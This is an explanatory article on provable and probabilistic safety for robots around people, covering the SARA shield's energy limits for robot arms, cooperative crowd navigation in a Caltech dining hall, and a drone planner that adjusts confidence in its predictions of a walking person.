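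The shield first treats clamping as possible whenever a person's capsule meets a table, a wall or two links of the arm at once. This rule alone would class most contacts at a table as clamping, so Thumm and colleagues added ways to rule clamping out. The shield can rule it out if the gap is wider than the body part. For this check, the researchers use body dimensions that 95% of people do not exceed, and assume that somebody will tell the system about anyone larger. The shield can also rule out clamping if the link is moving away from the table, but it must establish this for every point on the link, since one end can swing down while the other rises. If a person's two hands overlap, the shield adds their thicknesses and applies the stricter of their limits.

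The energy limit then sets a speed. Since energy is half the mass times the speed squared,

v = √(2E / m)

where m is the effective mass of the arm, meaning how heavy it is to whoever it hits at that point and in that posture. Thumm and colleagues calculated 4.26 kilograms for their arm in a collision test. A blunt contact with a hand may therefore happen at √(2 × 0.49 / 4.26), or 0.48 metres a second. The shield derives the energy from the motion of all the joints, so the speeds below are approximate.

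| Contact with a hand | Energy limit | Highest speed at 4.26 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt surface, clamped or free | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand free | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Sharp edge, hand clamped | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

With a sharp tool, the arm can move more than four times as fast if the shield can rule out clamping. The same calculation shows why Thumm and colleagues reject a simpler rule in ISO 10218, which counts any contact below 0.25 metres a second as safe. At that speed this arm has 0.13 joules of kinetic energy, nearly seven times the limit for an edge against a clamped hand and slightly above the limit for a blunt knock to the face.

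Surprisingly, the limit for a sharp wedge striking a free hand is 2 joules, four times the limit for a blunt surface, probably because the limits come from different kinds of experiment. The blunt limits are those of the ISO standard, and in the studies supporting them, volunteers reported when they began to feel pain. The limits for sharp shapes come from examining pigs' feet for damage after collisions, so a guarantee based on them covers injury but not pain.

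Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, re-analysed the pig data and added 1,080 collisions in which the tool scraped along the skin instead of hitting it squarely. The tool cut the skin 80 times at 70 degrees and 27 times at 45 degrees. They set each threshold at the fifth percentile, near the lowest energy at which an injury appeared, so a few injuries may occur below it. They note that pig skin is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, while the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick. The proof can therefore establish that the arm stays below 0.02 joules, but the claim that this energy is harmless to a particular person's hand rests on a comparison with pigs.

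### How much faster, and how gentle

To measure how much the shield slows the arm, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at the robot's table, each doing five tasks for three minutes per task. The tasks were stacking blocks, building towers, solving a puzzle, driving in screws and assembling two parts of a modular robot. The researchers replayed the 30 recordings in simulation while the arm moved back and forth between two places on the table. They compared how far it got along its path under each safety method with how far it got without protection.

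| Safety method (blunt tool) | Progress | Provably safe under the study's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop just before contact becomes possible | 59.2% | Yes |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m | 64.5% | No |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming a motionless person | 83.4% | No |
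| SARA shield, with every contact assumed to be clamping | 82.3% | Yes |
| SARA shield | 92.6% | Yes |

Distinguishing clamped from free contacts accounts for about ten percentage points of SARA shield's lead. Most of its remaining advantage over the method that scored 59.2% comes from a weaker safety guarantee, because SARA shield lets a moving arm touch people and the other method doesn't. A person may reasonably prefer the slower robot. Thumm and colleagues report how far the arm got, but not whether people finished their own work sooner or minded the occasional contact.

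The arm also stood still during the recordings, so nobody in them could flinch from it, wait for it or reach round it. A trial in which a person did the same tasks beside the real, moving arm partly addresses this concern. The arm made 93.7% of its unshielded progress with SARA shield and 55.9% with the stop-before-contact method, both close to the simulated figures.

The researchers tested the energy limits separately. For clamping, they drove the arm into a certified measuring device that imitates the stiffness of different body parts. They tested each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts five times, and none of the 100 readings exceeded its limit. But they entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand and made sure that the shield detected clamping, so they did not test whether the shield would recognise a contact correctly, only what the arm does once it has.

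For free contact, Thumm and colleagues had the arm hit a pendulum of varying weight 145 times and calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. The pendulum never gained more energy than the limit that applied. By conservation of energy, this gives only a lower bound on the arm's own energy, because the pendulum gains less than the arm carries if the contact absorbs some energy or the two masses differ. Thumm and colleagues mistakenly treat it as an upper bound. At higher speeds the readings fell well below the limit, and the researchers suspect that the contact was less elastic than they had assumed. The test shows that the arm delivered an acceptable amount of energy to objects about as heavy as a human forearm or arm, but it doesn't confirm that the arm carried no more energy than the shield calculated.

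### What the proof takes for granted

The shield needs the position of every limb to within a fixed error and delay. Motion tracking can provide this in a laboratory, but in a kitchen or hospital ward people do not wear markers, furniture hides their arms, and visitors walk in unannounced. The shield has no capsule for an undetected person, so it may allow the arm to move into them at full speed.

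The speed limit of 1.6 metres a second comes from ISO 13855, a standard for placing safety barriers around machines. Thumm and Althoff had used 2 metres a second, from the same standard, which would add 12 centimetres to the stopping distance calculated above. A running child, or an adult who stumbles, can move faster than either speed. If someone approaches at 3 metres a second from 70 centimetres away, they meet the gripper after about 0.18 seconds. The gripper is then still moving at 0.6 metres a second and has nearly 0.8 joules of kinetic energy, well over the limit for a blunt contact with a hand.

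Thumm and colleagues, like most researchers who work on power and force limiting, also assume that nobody actively moves into a hurtful contact. But the shield's prediction of where a hand might be allows for hand speeds of up to 1.6 metres a second, while its estimate of how hard the impact will be leaves out the hand's own motion. If a gripper moving at the permitted 0.48 metres a second meets a hand coming the other way at 1.6, they close at 2.08 metres a second, and the energy of the impact is about 19 times what it would be with the hand at rest. It may be fair to expect a trained worker not to swing an arm into a robot, but it is much less fair to expect that of a toddler, a confused patient, or anyone who turns round without looking.

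Clamping detection needs a map of everything that could trap a person. Tables and walls in a work cell stay in place, but in a home someone may leave a drawer open. If the drawer is missing from the map, the shield may classify a clamped hand as free and allow a sharp tool to hit it at 0.42 metres a second instead of 0.10.

Finally, the shield needs a model of the robot itself, including its masses, the shape of its tool and how closely it follows its planned path. These stay stable in a factory, where an arm may hold the same tool for months. A household robot's mass changes when it picks up a saucepan, and its worst-case shape changes when it picks up a knife.

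### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Several later systems relax one of these conditions or extend the method to new controllers. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) applies the same check to diffusion policies, networks that learn from human demonstrations and produce short sequences of actions. The filter keeps the arm on its planned path and only slows or stops it. In 30 runs of each real-world task, the unfiltered networks broke the safety rules in every run, for 56% of the time on average, and the filtered ones never did. Task success was 79% without the filter and 80% with it. In a sorting task, a filter that instead steers the arm away from people had a success rate of 43%, compared with 80% for the filter that keeps to the path, because steering pushed the arm into positions unlike any in the demonstrations.

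One task was to feed a person with a fork. Because of the risk to the eye, Römer and colleagues set the energy limit at 0.001 joules, which corresponds to about 2 centimetres a second for an arm with an effective mass of 4.26 kilograms. They measured the success rate on a printed face with a hole for a mouth, and separately demonstrated the task on a real person. The filter kept the fork gentle but did not improve the success rate, which was 63% with or without it.

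In April 2026, *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues) extended the Munich researchers' method, replacing motion tracking with cameras and the fixed speed limit with a learned prediction of the person's next movements. The new version sizes the capsules by conformal prediction, which measures a predictor's errors on recordings it has not seen and sets a margin that covers nearly all of those errors, 99.99% in this case. The typical volume that the robot had to avoid shrank by a factor of 7.6 compared with the worst-case method.

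The older proof covers every movement that its assumptions allow, while the newer one shows with 99.999% confidence that dangerous failures happen at most 9.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> times an hour, or about once in a million hours. That rate is just inside the range that makers of collaborative robots commonly aim for. The limit applies to people who move like those in the recordings and who spend 2.3 minutes of each hour in the robot's path. The test data came from only one person, and the calibration data from half the recordings of another. The researchers also removed every test movement faster than 2 metres a second, because the standard assumes there are none. They assume a single person in view and state that the result is necessary but not sufficient for certification, partly because their system has no backup hardware. In trials on a real arm, which again allowed no contact, the robot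 always stopped before the person could reach it.

Factories already run robots without fences or proofs of this kind. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, put a two-armed robot on a live production line for electric motors in South Korea, where it inserted and soldered cables for over five hours and completed 108 motors. A neural network estimates from laser scans which parts of the workspace are occupied. The robot slows when something enters an outer zone and stops when something enters an inner one. Each motor took about 172 seconds overall, against 159 without pauses and slowdowns, so sharing the space added roughly 8% to the time. In simulation, a zone method of this general kind left the Munich arm with 6.8% of its progress. The method did far better here largely because a worker needed to approach only every 12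 to 15 minutes. Something as elaborate as SARA shield is most justified where a person and a robot work at the same table all day.

### Can a proof cover the physical world?

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems, and machines such as DNA synthesisers, should carry mathematical proofs that they cannot cause certain harms. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such proofs are out of reach. He thought that they need a faithful model, and that for the harms that matter most, nobody has a complete enough model or could measure enough to use one. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. He also pointed out that buyers have no easy way of knowing that the machine they received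 matches the one in the proof. He illustrated what formal verification achieves with the lander that delivered the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers verified its software for internal errors, but nobody proved that it would land, and about half of all Mars missions have failed. At best, he expected guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods.

Omohundro answered that engineers can design machines to be verifiable, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones, and avoid exposing the public to machines that can't be verified. A DNA synthesiser, for example, doesn't need to predict what a sequence will do to a body if it only makes sequences that have a valid digital signature from a regulator. He accepted that no proof prevents physical breakdowns, and wanted designers to limit how likely they are and how much damage they do. Another participant objected that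 engineering rules work partly because the people following them mean well, and that a builder who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably follow every rule and still bring it down.

SARA shield is a good test of this disagreement, and it supports Omohundro on method. The proof doesn't need a complete model of a human being, only a position, a top speed and a table of limits. It covers the braking and not the learned controller. The induction also weakens Dickson's point about short periods, since a chain of checks that each cover a moment can protect someone for as long as the assumptions hold. So a useful proof about a physical machine near people is possible, and SARA shield has run on a real arm beside a person.

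Dickson is right that the uncertainty moves into the proof's assumptions. The person's position comes from cameras, the top speed from a standard, and the energy considered harmless from tests on volunteers and pigs' feet. No theorem can confirm any of these. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), a review of the field, also concludes that such guarantees depend on the models of contact and injury. Omohundro expected AI to make theorem proving easy, but that would help little here, because the proofs in the SARA papers take up only a few pages. The difficult part is finding out how people move and what hurts them.

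The objection about bad intentions holds for some harms but not others. A hostile controller cannot make the arm strike harder than the limits allow, because the shield checks every motion. But the specification limits only impact energy. If the controller told the arm to pour boiling water over someone, the shield would allow it as long as the arm moved gently.

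## A robot crossing a crowded cafeteria

An arm running SARA shield can stop for a person and resume its work when they step back. A mobile robot in a busy hall may never get that chance. If it stops whenever a collision is possible, it will stand still until the crowd thins. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described this failure in 2010 and called it the freezing robot problem. Trautman then tested a remedy in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. His robot has no formal proof of safety and depends on people making room for it, so the study is a fair test of the idea that treating people as partners instead of obstacles makes a robot robust.

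### Why better forecasts do not unfreeze the robot

A planner (the software that chooses the robot's route) usually forecasts where each person will be over the next few seconds, then looks for a route that avoids all the forecast positions. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) explains that the forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. If the planner can be wrong about someone's velocity by 0.3 metres a second in any direction, it can be wrong about their position by 1.2 metres after four seconds. In a crowd, these regions of uncertainty overlap until every route looks unsafe, and the robot stops or takes a long detour. Worst-case reachable sets, like those of the Munich shield, would fill the room even sooner.

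The obvious remedy is a better forecast of each person's path, but Trautman shows that even a perfect one can leave the robot stuck. Suppose the planner knows exactly where all *n* people will walk. The cost of a robot path f<sub>R</sub> is then

J(f<sub>R</sub>) = c(f<sub>R</sub>, z̄<sub>1</sub>, …, z̄<sub>n</sub>)

where z̄<sub>1</sub> to z̄<sub>n</sub> are the people's known paths and *c* adds the length of the robot's path to penalties for colliding with anyone. The people's paths are fixed, so the planner can only thread the robot between them. Each extra person on the same floor takes away free space, and the cost of the best remaining route rises. Uncertainty about the paths can only raise it further. The crowd need not even be dense, since two people walking shoulder to shoulder can block a corridor.

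The supposedly perfect forecast in this argument assumes that the robot doesn't affect people's paths. But pairs walking in a corridor draw apart when somebody comes the other way, and video from a university building in Zurich shows a whole group spreading out to let one person through. A forecast that included such reactions would include the gap people open for the robot. The argument therefore counts against forecasting people separately from the robot, but leaves open how much accuracy helps once the two are forecast together.

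### A model in which people make room

A planner can account for people's reactions by predicting what they will do given the robot's path. Trautman rejects this approach because the planner could then choose a path that relies on everyone getting out of the way, which would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. He instead treats the robot as another member of the crowd and predicts everyone's path jointly.

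His model, called interacting Gaussian processes, starts with a separate prediction for each person and one for the robot. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole paths. Software fits it to recordings of people walking, so it favours fairly straight paths with gentle curves, and then updates it as the cameras report where a person has gone. The separate predictions are multiplied together, along with a factor that penalises closeness:

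p(f<sub>R</sub>, f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>n</sub> | z) = (1/Z) × ψ × p(f<sub>R</sub> | z<sub>R</sub>) × p(f<sub>1</sub> | z<sub>1</sub>) × … × p(f<sub>n</sub> | z<sub>n</sub>)

Here f<sub>R</sub> is the robot's path and f<sub>1</sub> to f<sub>n</sub> are the people's paths. The observations so far are z, of which z<sub>R</sub> concerns the robot and z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>n</sub> the individual people. Each p(f<sub>i</sub> | z<sub>i</sub>) is the probability of one path, judged from that person's movements alone. Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The closeness factor ψ is a product over every pair of agents and every time step:

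ψ = ∏ [1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)]

In this formula, d is the distance between the two agents at that moment, h sets how much space they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they repel each other. Trautman took h from the closest approach of two pedestrians and set α between 0.9 and 0.99. When the agents are far apart, the factor is nearly 1 and has almost no effect. When they would be in the same place, it falls to 1 − α, which makes that combination of paths very unlikely.

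Suppose the robot enters a corridor 2.2 metres wide as two people approach side by side, each 0.3 metres from the centre line. There is no comfortable gap between them or beside them. Say that each person, judged alone, will keep to their line with probability 0.7 and move over, to 0.8 metres from the centre, with probability 0.3. The robot has a goal at the far end, so its own prediction gives 0.9 to driving down the middle and 0.1 to backing out. Take h = 0.4 metres and α = 0.99, and count only the moment of passing. The closeness factor between the robot and one person is then 0.25 if that person keeps their line and 0.87 if they move over. (The example ignores the factor between the two people, who are walking together by choice.)

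| Robot | The two people | Separate predictions multiplied | Closeness factor ψ | Result before dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives through | Both keep their lines | 0.441 | 0.064 | 0.028 |
| Drives through | One particular person moves over | 0.189 | 0.219 | 0.041 |
| Drives through | Both move over | 0.081 | 0.750 | 0.061 |
| Backs out | Both keep their lines | 0.049 | 1 | 0.049 |

A planner that forecasts people separately uses each person's most likely path, so it assumes that both will stay on course. Driving through then scores 0.9 × 0.064, or 0.058, and backing out scores 0.1, so the robot backs out. The joint model gives its highest score to the row in which the robot drives through and both people move over. The robot takes the first step of that plan, observes what happens and recalculates, about ten times a second.

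The robot also relies on people moving over. Among the outcomes in which it drives through, both people do so only about 35% of the time, and in 16% neither does. The planner follows the single most likely combination of paths without accounting for how bad the others would be. If each person's chance of moving over were 0.1 instead of 0.3, backing out would score highest. The closeness factor also never reaches zero, so the formula makes a collision improbable but does not rule it out.

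### Lunchtime at Caltech

The dining hall suited the test because people crossed it in all directions between the pizza counter, the buffet and the soda fountain. The robot, a wheeled Pioneer 3-DX limited to 0.3 metres a second, had to travel six metres through the middle. Three stereo cameras in the ceiling tracked the diners. The planner considered only the five most likely to collide with the robot, because it could not compute fast enough to consider thirty. Signs at the entrances warned people about the robot, but the diners received no training.

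Trautman compared five ways of driving the robot over 488 runs. Two used the joint model. The simpler one gave each person a single destination, while the fuller one allowed for several possible destinations and uncertainty about when the person would reach them. A non-cooperative planner used the fuller path predictions but treated people's most likely paths as fixed. A reactive planner, based on the "dynamic window" method of earlier museum tour-guide robots, planned half a second ahead and chose the highest speed that kept the estimated chance of collision low enough. In the remaining 85 runs, six human operators steered the robot by remote control.

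Trautman followed the robot with an emergency stop. He pressed it when the robot came within a metre of a person or wall and the robot, or the person, did not appear to be making progress towards avoiding a collision. Runs he stopped counted as unsafe, so "unsafe" means that he judged a collision was coming, not that one occurred. He had designed the cooperative planners and presumably knew which planner was running.

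The fuller cooperative planner also generally faced sparser crowds than the non-cooperative planner. Of its 108 runs, 74 fell in the three sparsest of eight density bands, compared with 52 of the non-cooperative planner's 126. The last column below corrects for this by applying each planner's unsafe rate in each band to the mix of crowd densities that the non-cooperative planner met.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted to the same crowds |
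|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Cooperative, one destination per person | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Cooperative, several possible destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, report that the non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as their cooperative planner. After the adjustment, it was unsafe about twice as often. That difference is still large and appears in most of the individual bands. In the band where the non-cooperative planner failed in 17 of 21 runs, for example, the fuller cooperative planner failed in two of seven. The simpler cooperative planner also beat the non-cooperative one, even though it forecast individuals more crudely, which supports the claim that cooperation matters more than detail about each person.

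The non-cooperative robot often failed by trying too hard to avoid people. It found no way through the crowd, crept along the edge of the room and could not steer precisely enough to avoid the walls. The reactive planner hardly moved above 0.55 people per square metre, so it waited until the crowd thinned and then crossed. In temporal logic terms, it violated a liveness property rather than a safety property, so a designer who cared only about collisions might prefer it.

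Trautman and colleagues also report that their planner performed comparably with human operators at densities near one person per square metre. This comparison covers only crossing times in completed runs, and the thesis pools the sparse data between 0.6 and 1.0 people per square metre. Every automatic planner in the study failed at the highest densities. The fuller cooperative planner made five runs in the two densest bands, and Trautman had to stop all of them. The human operators needed no emergency stops at any density, although they found driving extremely difficult above 0.8 people per square metre.

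### Cooperation is an assumption

The joint model assumes that people keep clear of a robot roughly as they keep clear of one another. If they don't, nothing in the model limits how close the robot may come. The Munich shield also relies on an assumption about people, but it assumes a specific top speed, which gives a clear threshold for violation that the joint model's assumption lacks.

People first have to notice the robot. The first version of the Caltech machine, a low base with a camera on a single arm, was practically invisible in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre, which one pedestrian attributed to its lack of human-sized volume. Trautman added more camera arms, a head about four feet high with a tablet computer for a face, and a sun hat. The formula assumes that people notice the robot, and these additions helped make that true. A diner looking at a phone or a small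 child running between tables may still not see it.

Trautman did consider people who see the robot and refuse to yield. As the robot gets closer, observations of the person's actual path outweigh the initial expectation that they will move, and the planner routes around them. This works if there is still time and space to turn, and the thesis puts no figure on either. The robot therefore had a cruder rule underneath, which set its forward speed to zero when a collision was imminent but let it keep turning in search of a way out. One diner worked this out and kept stepping round to stay in front of it, in what the researchers came to call the robot dance. The robot did no harm, but credit for that belongs to the stopping rule, which assumes nothing about goodwill. (The drone in the next section handles uncooperative behaviour more systematically, by lowering its confidence in its human model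 when a person does not move as predicted.)

In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) argue that a hand-set closeness factor such as h assumes something about how far people will give way that the observations do not support. They instead calculate the factor from the spread of each person's predicted paths, which they call the person's "flexibility". But a wide spread may only mean that the software cannot predict well where someone is going, in which case it would treat an erratic toddler as unusually accommodating. Trautman and Patel admit that their account of people's willingness to compromise is impoverished.

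Trautman and Patel also distrust tests on simulated crowds, because simulated people yield too easily. One of their own planners had no collisions in a standard simulator, yet came dangerously close to someone in 17% of runs among recorded pedestrians. A learned policy that had never collided in its designers' own study did the same. Recorded pedestrians are unrealistic in the opposite way, because they cannot react to the robot. The two researchers conclude that such tests can show that a planner will probably fail in the real world, but not that it will work.

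In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) measured cooperation between people and a real robot in a trial with 80 participants in Michigan and Toulouse. Two participants at a time built towers of blocks at workstations around a space 3.5 metres square while a robot drove between the workstations. The researchers scored how much each party changed course to avoid an approaching collision, with a positive score for moving out of the way and a negative score for moving further into it.

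| Site and robot | Robot's score towards people | People's score towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 24.5 kg Stretch | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse, 227 kg PR2 | 0.183 | 0.024 |

People did much less of the avoiding than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan they did not cooperate at all on average. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the slim Stretch was easier to ignore than the bulky PR2, though the sites differed in other ways too. CoHAN, one of the planners they tested, assumes that people and the robot share the avoiding equally. Its forecasts were reasonable in Toulouse, where they were off by 0.95 metres on average, but in Michigan they were off by 1.51 metres, the worst of any method.

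These results do not refute the dining-hall study, because people stacking blocks in a cramped room have less reason to step aside than people walking to a buffet. But the results mean that a designer needs to check the assumption that people will step aside before relying on it in a new building or with a new robot.

### Whether better prediction means better navigation

Trautman's argument implies that accurately predicting individuals' movements should matter less than one might expect. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested this in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, using a self-balancing robot in a small laboratory space. They gave the same planner either predictions from a neural network trained on pedestrian recordings or a crude forecast that everyone would keep their present speed and direction. Some participants walked normally, while others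 played an "aggressive" person, who walked straight ahead and left the robot to do all the avoiding, or a "distracted" one, who suddenly turned back.

The stronger version of the network, which makes 20 guesses, had the lower average error in all three conditions, including 0.26 metres against 0.39 with cooperative people. Yet Poddar and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in how close the robot came to people or how long it took. With only 10 or 20 trials per planner in each condition, they could have missed a modest benefit. The network's advantage may also be overstated, because in their comparisons on recorded and simulated crowds they scored it by its best guess, and a robot in a crowd can't know which guess that is. A version that made one guess did worse than the crude forecast with aggressive and distracted people.

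Stratton and colleagues asked the same question in a larger study of five methods. When forecasts were more accurate, people walked more smoothly but did not report less discomfort or a lighter workload, and people and robot together got slightly less done. With the most productive method, the robot made no forecasts and drove to its next workstation without taking account of people. Some participants found this robot more predictable, but participants reported more discomfort beside it than beside the robot that used a neural network to forecast everyone's movements jointly.

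Average error is a poor guide partly because errors of the same size can have different consequences. If the planner underestimates a person's walking speed by half a metre a second, the robot may pull out in front of them. Overestimating it by the same amount only makes the robot wait.

Some evidence points the other way. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) compared a learned forecast with the constant-speed one on a real robot, and the learned version kept safety margins 41–75% wider and moved more smoothly. Its forecasts became broader and more cautious once the robot was moving among people, so caution may explain the wider margins as much as accuracy does. In the experiments of *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the planner that navigated best did not consistently have the most accurate forecasts, but it did predict people's movements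 jointly, which fits Trautman's explanation. Another version seemed to make people keep away from the robot, which the researchers counted against it even though it would have cleared a path.

### Crowds in 2026

Some recent planners rely less on people yielding to the robot. In *HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the robot looks for a group already heading roughly its way and follows it, since the people in front open a path for those behind. A learned policy picks the point to follow, and a conventional planner steers towards it while keeping its distance from others. In simulation this reduced freezing compared with the other planners tested, and the researchers then ran the robot through dense crowds at a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining it. The method needs a group going the robot's way, which Caltech's dining hall seldom had because diners crossed it in every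 direction.

A dense crowd can also leave a robot lost. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* that people hide the walls and corners a robot uses to work out its position. When this happens, their robot heads for a spot with clearer landmarks. Trautman's robot had only six metres to go, so it could estimate its position from the turning of its wheels.

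The old failures still occur in light traffic. *CoopUQ* (2026), which presents a planner that accounts for uncertainty in its forecasts, reports 48 real-world trials in four everyday settings, with one to three pedestrians. When people surrounded a robot and blocked the free space, it sometimes hit a wall. Among tables and sofas, it sometimes slowed down or shuffled back and forth until time ran out. Trautman had seen both failures at Caltech, the first from his non-cooperative planner and roughly the second from his reactive one.

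Progress since then is hard to measure because researchers rarely test under comparable conditions. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) observes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled densities or tests in crowds denser than those used in development. Trautman's counts for each density band, whatever their faults, do show the density at which each of his planners stopped working.

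## A drone that checks its own predictions of a walking person

Trautman's robot in the dining hall relied on people making room for it. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assumed instead that the person ignores the robot, so the robot has to do all the avoiding. Their software for a small drone forecasts where a walking person will go, compares each forecast with what the person does next, and leaves more room when the forecasts have been poor. It combines these forecasts with a proved limit on how far the drone can stray from its planned path.

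In their main example, Fisac and colleagues let a drone accept a plan if its estimated chance of collision is at most 1%, rather than requiring it to rule out every collision. The drone flies inside a space 3.66 metres square at up to 0.25 metres a second in each direction, while a person walks through at about 1 metre a second. Someone in the middle could reach any wall in under two seconds, whereas the drone needs about 15 seconds to cross. If the drone had to avoid everywhere the person could reach, it would usually freeze.

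### Forecasting a person who mostly takes the short way

The forecast uses a noisily rational model, which economists and cognitive scientists developed to describe how people choose. It assumes that people usually pick the action that serves their goal best, and pick worse actions less often the worse they are. In the drone's case the goal is a place in the room, and the value of a step is the total distance the person would then have to walk, with a minus sign:

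Q(x, u; g) = −‖u‖ − ‖x + u − g‖

Here x is the person's position, u the step, g the goal, and ‖ ‖ the length of a line. The probability of a step rises exponentially with its value:

P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β Q(x, u; g)) / Σ<sub>u′</sub> exp(β Q(x, u′; g))

The sum runs over all the steps the person could take, so the probabilities add up to one. β sets how much a longer route lowers a step's probability. Each extra metre of walking makes a step about 22,000 times less likely if β is 10, but only 2.7 times less likely if β is 1. If β is 0.05, all directions are almost equally likely.

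Researchers traditionally call β the rationality coefficient, but Fisac and colleagues call it model confidence. A person who steps round spilled coffee is behaving sensibly, and she looks irrational to the drone only because its software doesn't know about the spill. A low β therefore means that the model currently explains her movements badly, whatever the reason.

The software doesn't fix β in advance. It holds about ten candidate values and a probability b(β) for each, and updates them by Bayes' rule whenever it observes a step:

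b<sub>new</sub>(β) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β) / Σ<sub>β′</sub> P(u | x; β′, g) b(β′)

The software raises the probability of the values of β that made the observed step likely and lowers the probability of the others. Between observations, it also moves the probabilities slightly closer to equal, so older steps gradually count for less.

Suppose a person is 4 metres from her assumed goal and can move one metre forward, left, right or back. The whole walk is 4 metres long if she first goes forward, 5.12 if she goes left or right, and 6 if she goes back. The drone considers only three values of β. She has been walking straight for some time, so it assigns nearly all the probability to the highest value, but then she steps left.

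| Model confidence β | Probability before the step | Chance of a left step at this β | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 0.0013% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 18.2% | 68.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 24.9% | 31.2% |

The left turn is about 14,000 times more likely at β = 1 than at β = 10, so this one step overturns the estimate. The forecast for her next step, averaged over the three values of β, therefore spreads out.

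| Her next step | Forecast before she turned | Forecast after she turned |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 99.0% | 45.6% |
| Left | 0.4% | 17.7% |
| Right | 0.4% | 23.9% |
| Back | 0.2% | 12.8% |

Before the turn, a drone with a 1% limit could fly through any of the four neighbouring squares except the one ahead of her. After the turn, it can't enter any of them. Right is now more likely than left because it leads back towards the goal. A planner with β fixed at 10 would have given the left turn a probability of one in 75,000, and even after the turn it would have given a probability of more than 99.9% to her heading for the goal next.

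### What the proof covers

A forecast of the person is not enough, because the drone doesn't fly exactly where its planner sends it. For speed, the planner treats the drone as a point that can change velocity instantly. The real drone has to tilt before it can speed up or slow down, and air currents push it off course. If the planned point is moving at 0.25 metres per second and suddenly reverses, a drone that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared will end up about 6 centimetres away from it by the time it matches the new velocity.

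*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) had shown how to put a guaranteed limit on this drift. The method uses reachability analysis, which the Munich shield applies to people, to calculate the largest possible gap between a detailed model of the drone and the simplified point. It assumes the worst about the planner's commands and about disturbances up to a stated strength. It produces a tracking-error bound, which is a box around the planned position that the drone never leaves, and the controller that keeps the drone inside it. The computation is slow, but engineers do it once, before the flight. During the flight, the planner needs only the size of the box.

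The bound holds for any path the planner proposes, provided the flight model is accurate and disturbances stay within the stated strength. *FaSTrack* (2021), the longer version of the work, still lists accounting for sensor error as future work. Sensor error mattered little in the drone laboratory, because a motion-capture system measured positions about 235 times a second.

Fisac and colleagues count it as a collision if the drone enters a square 30 centimetres wide centred on the person, at any height. They widen this square by the size of the box, so if the drone can stray 6 centimetres either way, the square becomes 42 centimetres across. For each moment of a candidate path, the planner adds up the forecast probability that the person will be inside a square of this widened size centred on the drone's planned position. If the total exceeds 1%, the planner rejects that point and every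 path through it. Fisac and colleagues prove that, if the forecast is right, the probability of a collision at any single moment is no higher than this total.

The collision square is small. Most adults' shoulders are wider than 30 centimetres, so a drone could brush someone's arm without entering the square. The square's size is a choice in the specification, and a larger one would leave less free space.

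### From one moment to a whole flight

The 1% limit is meant to apply to the whole path. Calculating the path's total risk exactly would require forecasting every complete walk the person might take, which is too slow to do in flight. Adding up the risks as if each moment were independent would greatly overestimate the total, because a person who isn't in the drone's way now is unlikely to be there a tenth of a second later. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest risk at any single moment as the risk of the whole path.

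They acknowledge that this can underestimate the risk. If a path has ten moments with a risk of 0.9% each, the planner records 0.9% for the whole path and accepts it. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the same few walks cause all ten risks, to 9%, if different walks cause each one. They argue that this is acceptable because the drone replans continually and can abandon a path when the estimated risk rises.

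| Statement | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside the box around its planned position | Proved for every path the planner can propose | The flight model, the limit on disturbances, accurate positions |
| At one moment, the collision risk is no higher than the forecast chance that the person is in the widened square | Proved, given the forecast | The forecast being right |
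| The person will be in that square with a probability of, say, 0.4% | Estimated | The assumed goals, the exponential formula, her recent steps |
| The collision risk over the whole path is at most 1% | Estimated, probably too low | Treating the riskiest moment as the whole risk |
| The drone will still have a safe path after the next update | Neither proved nor estimated | |

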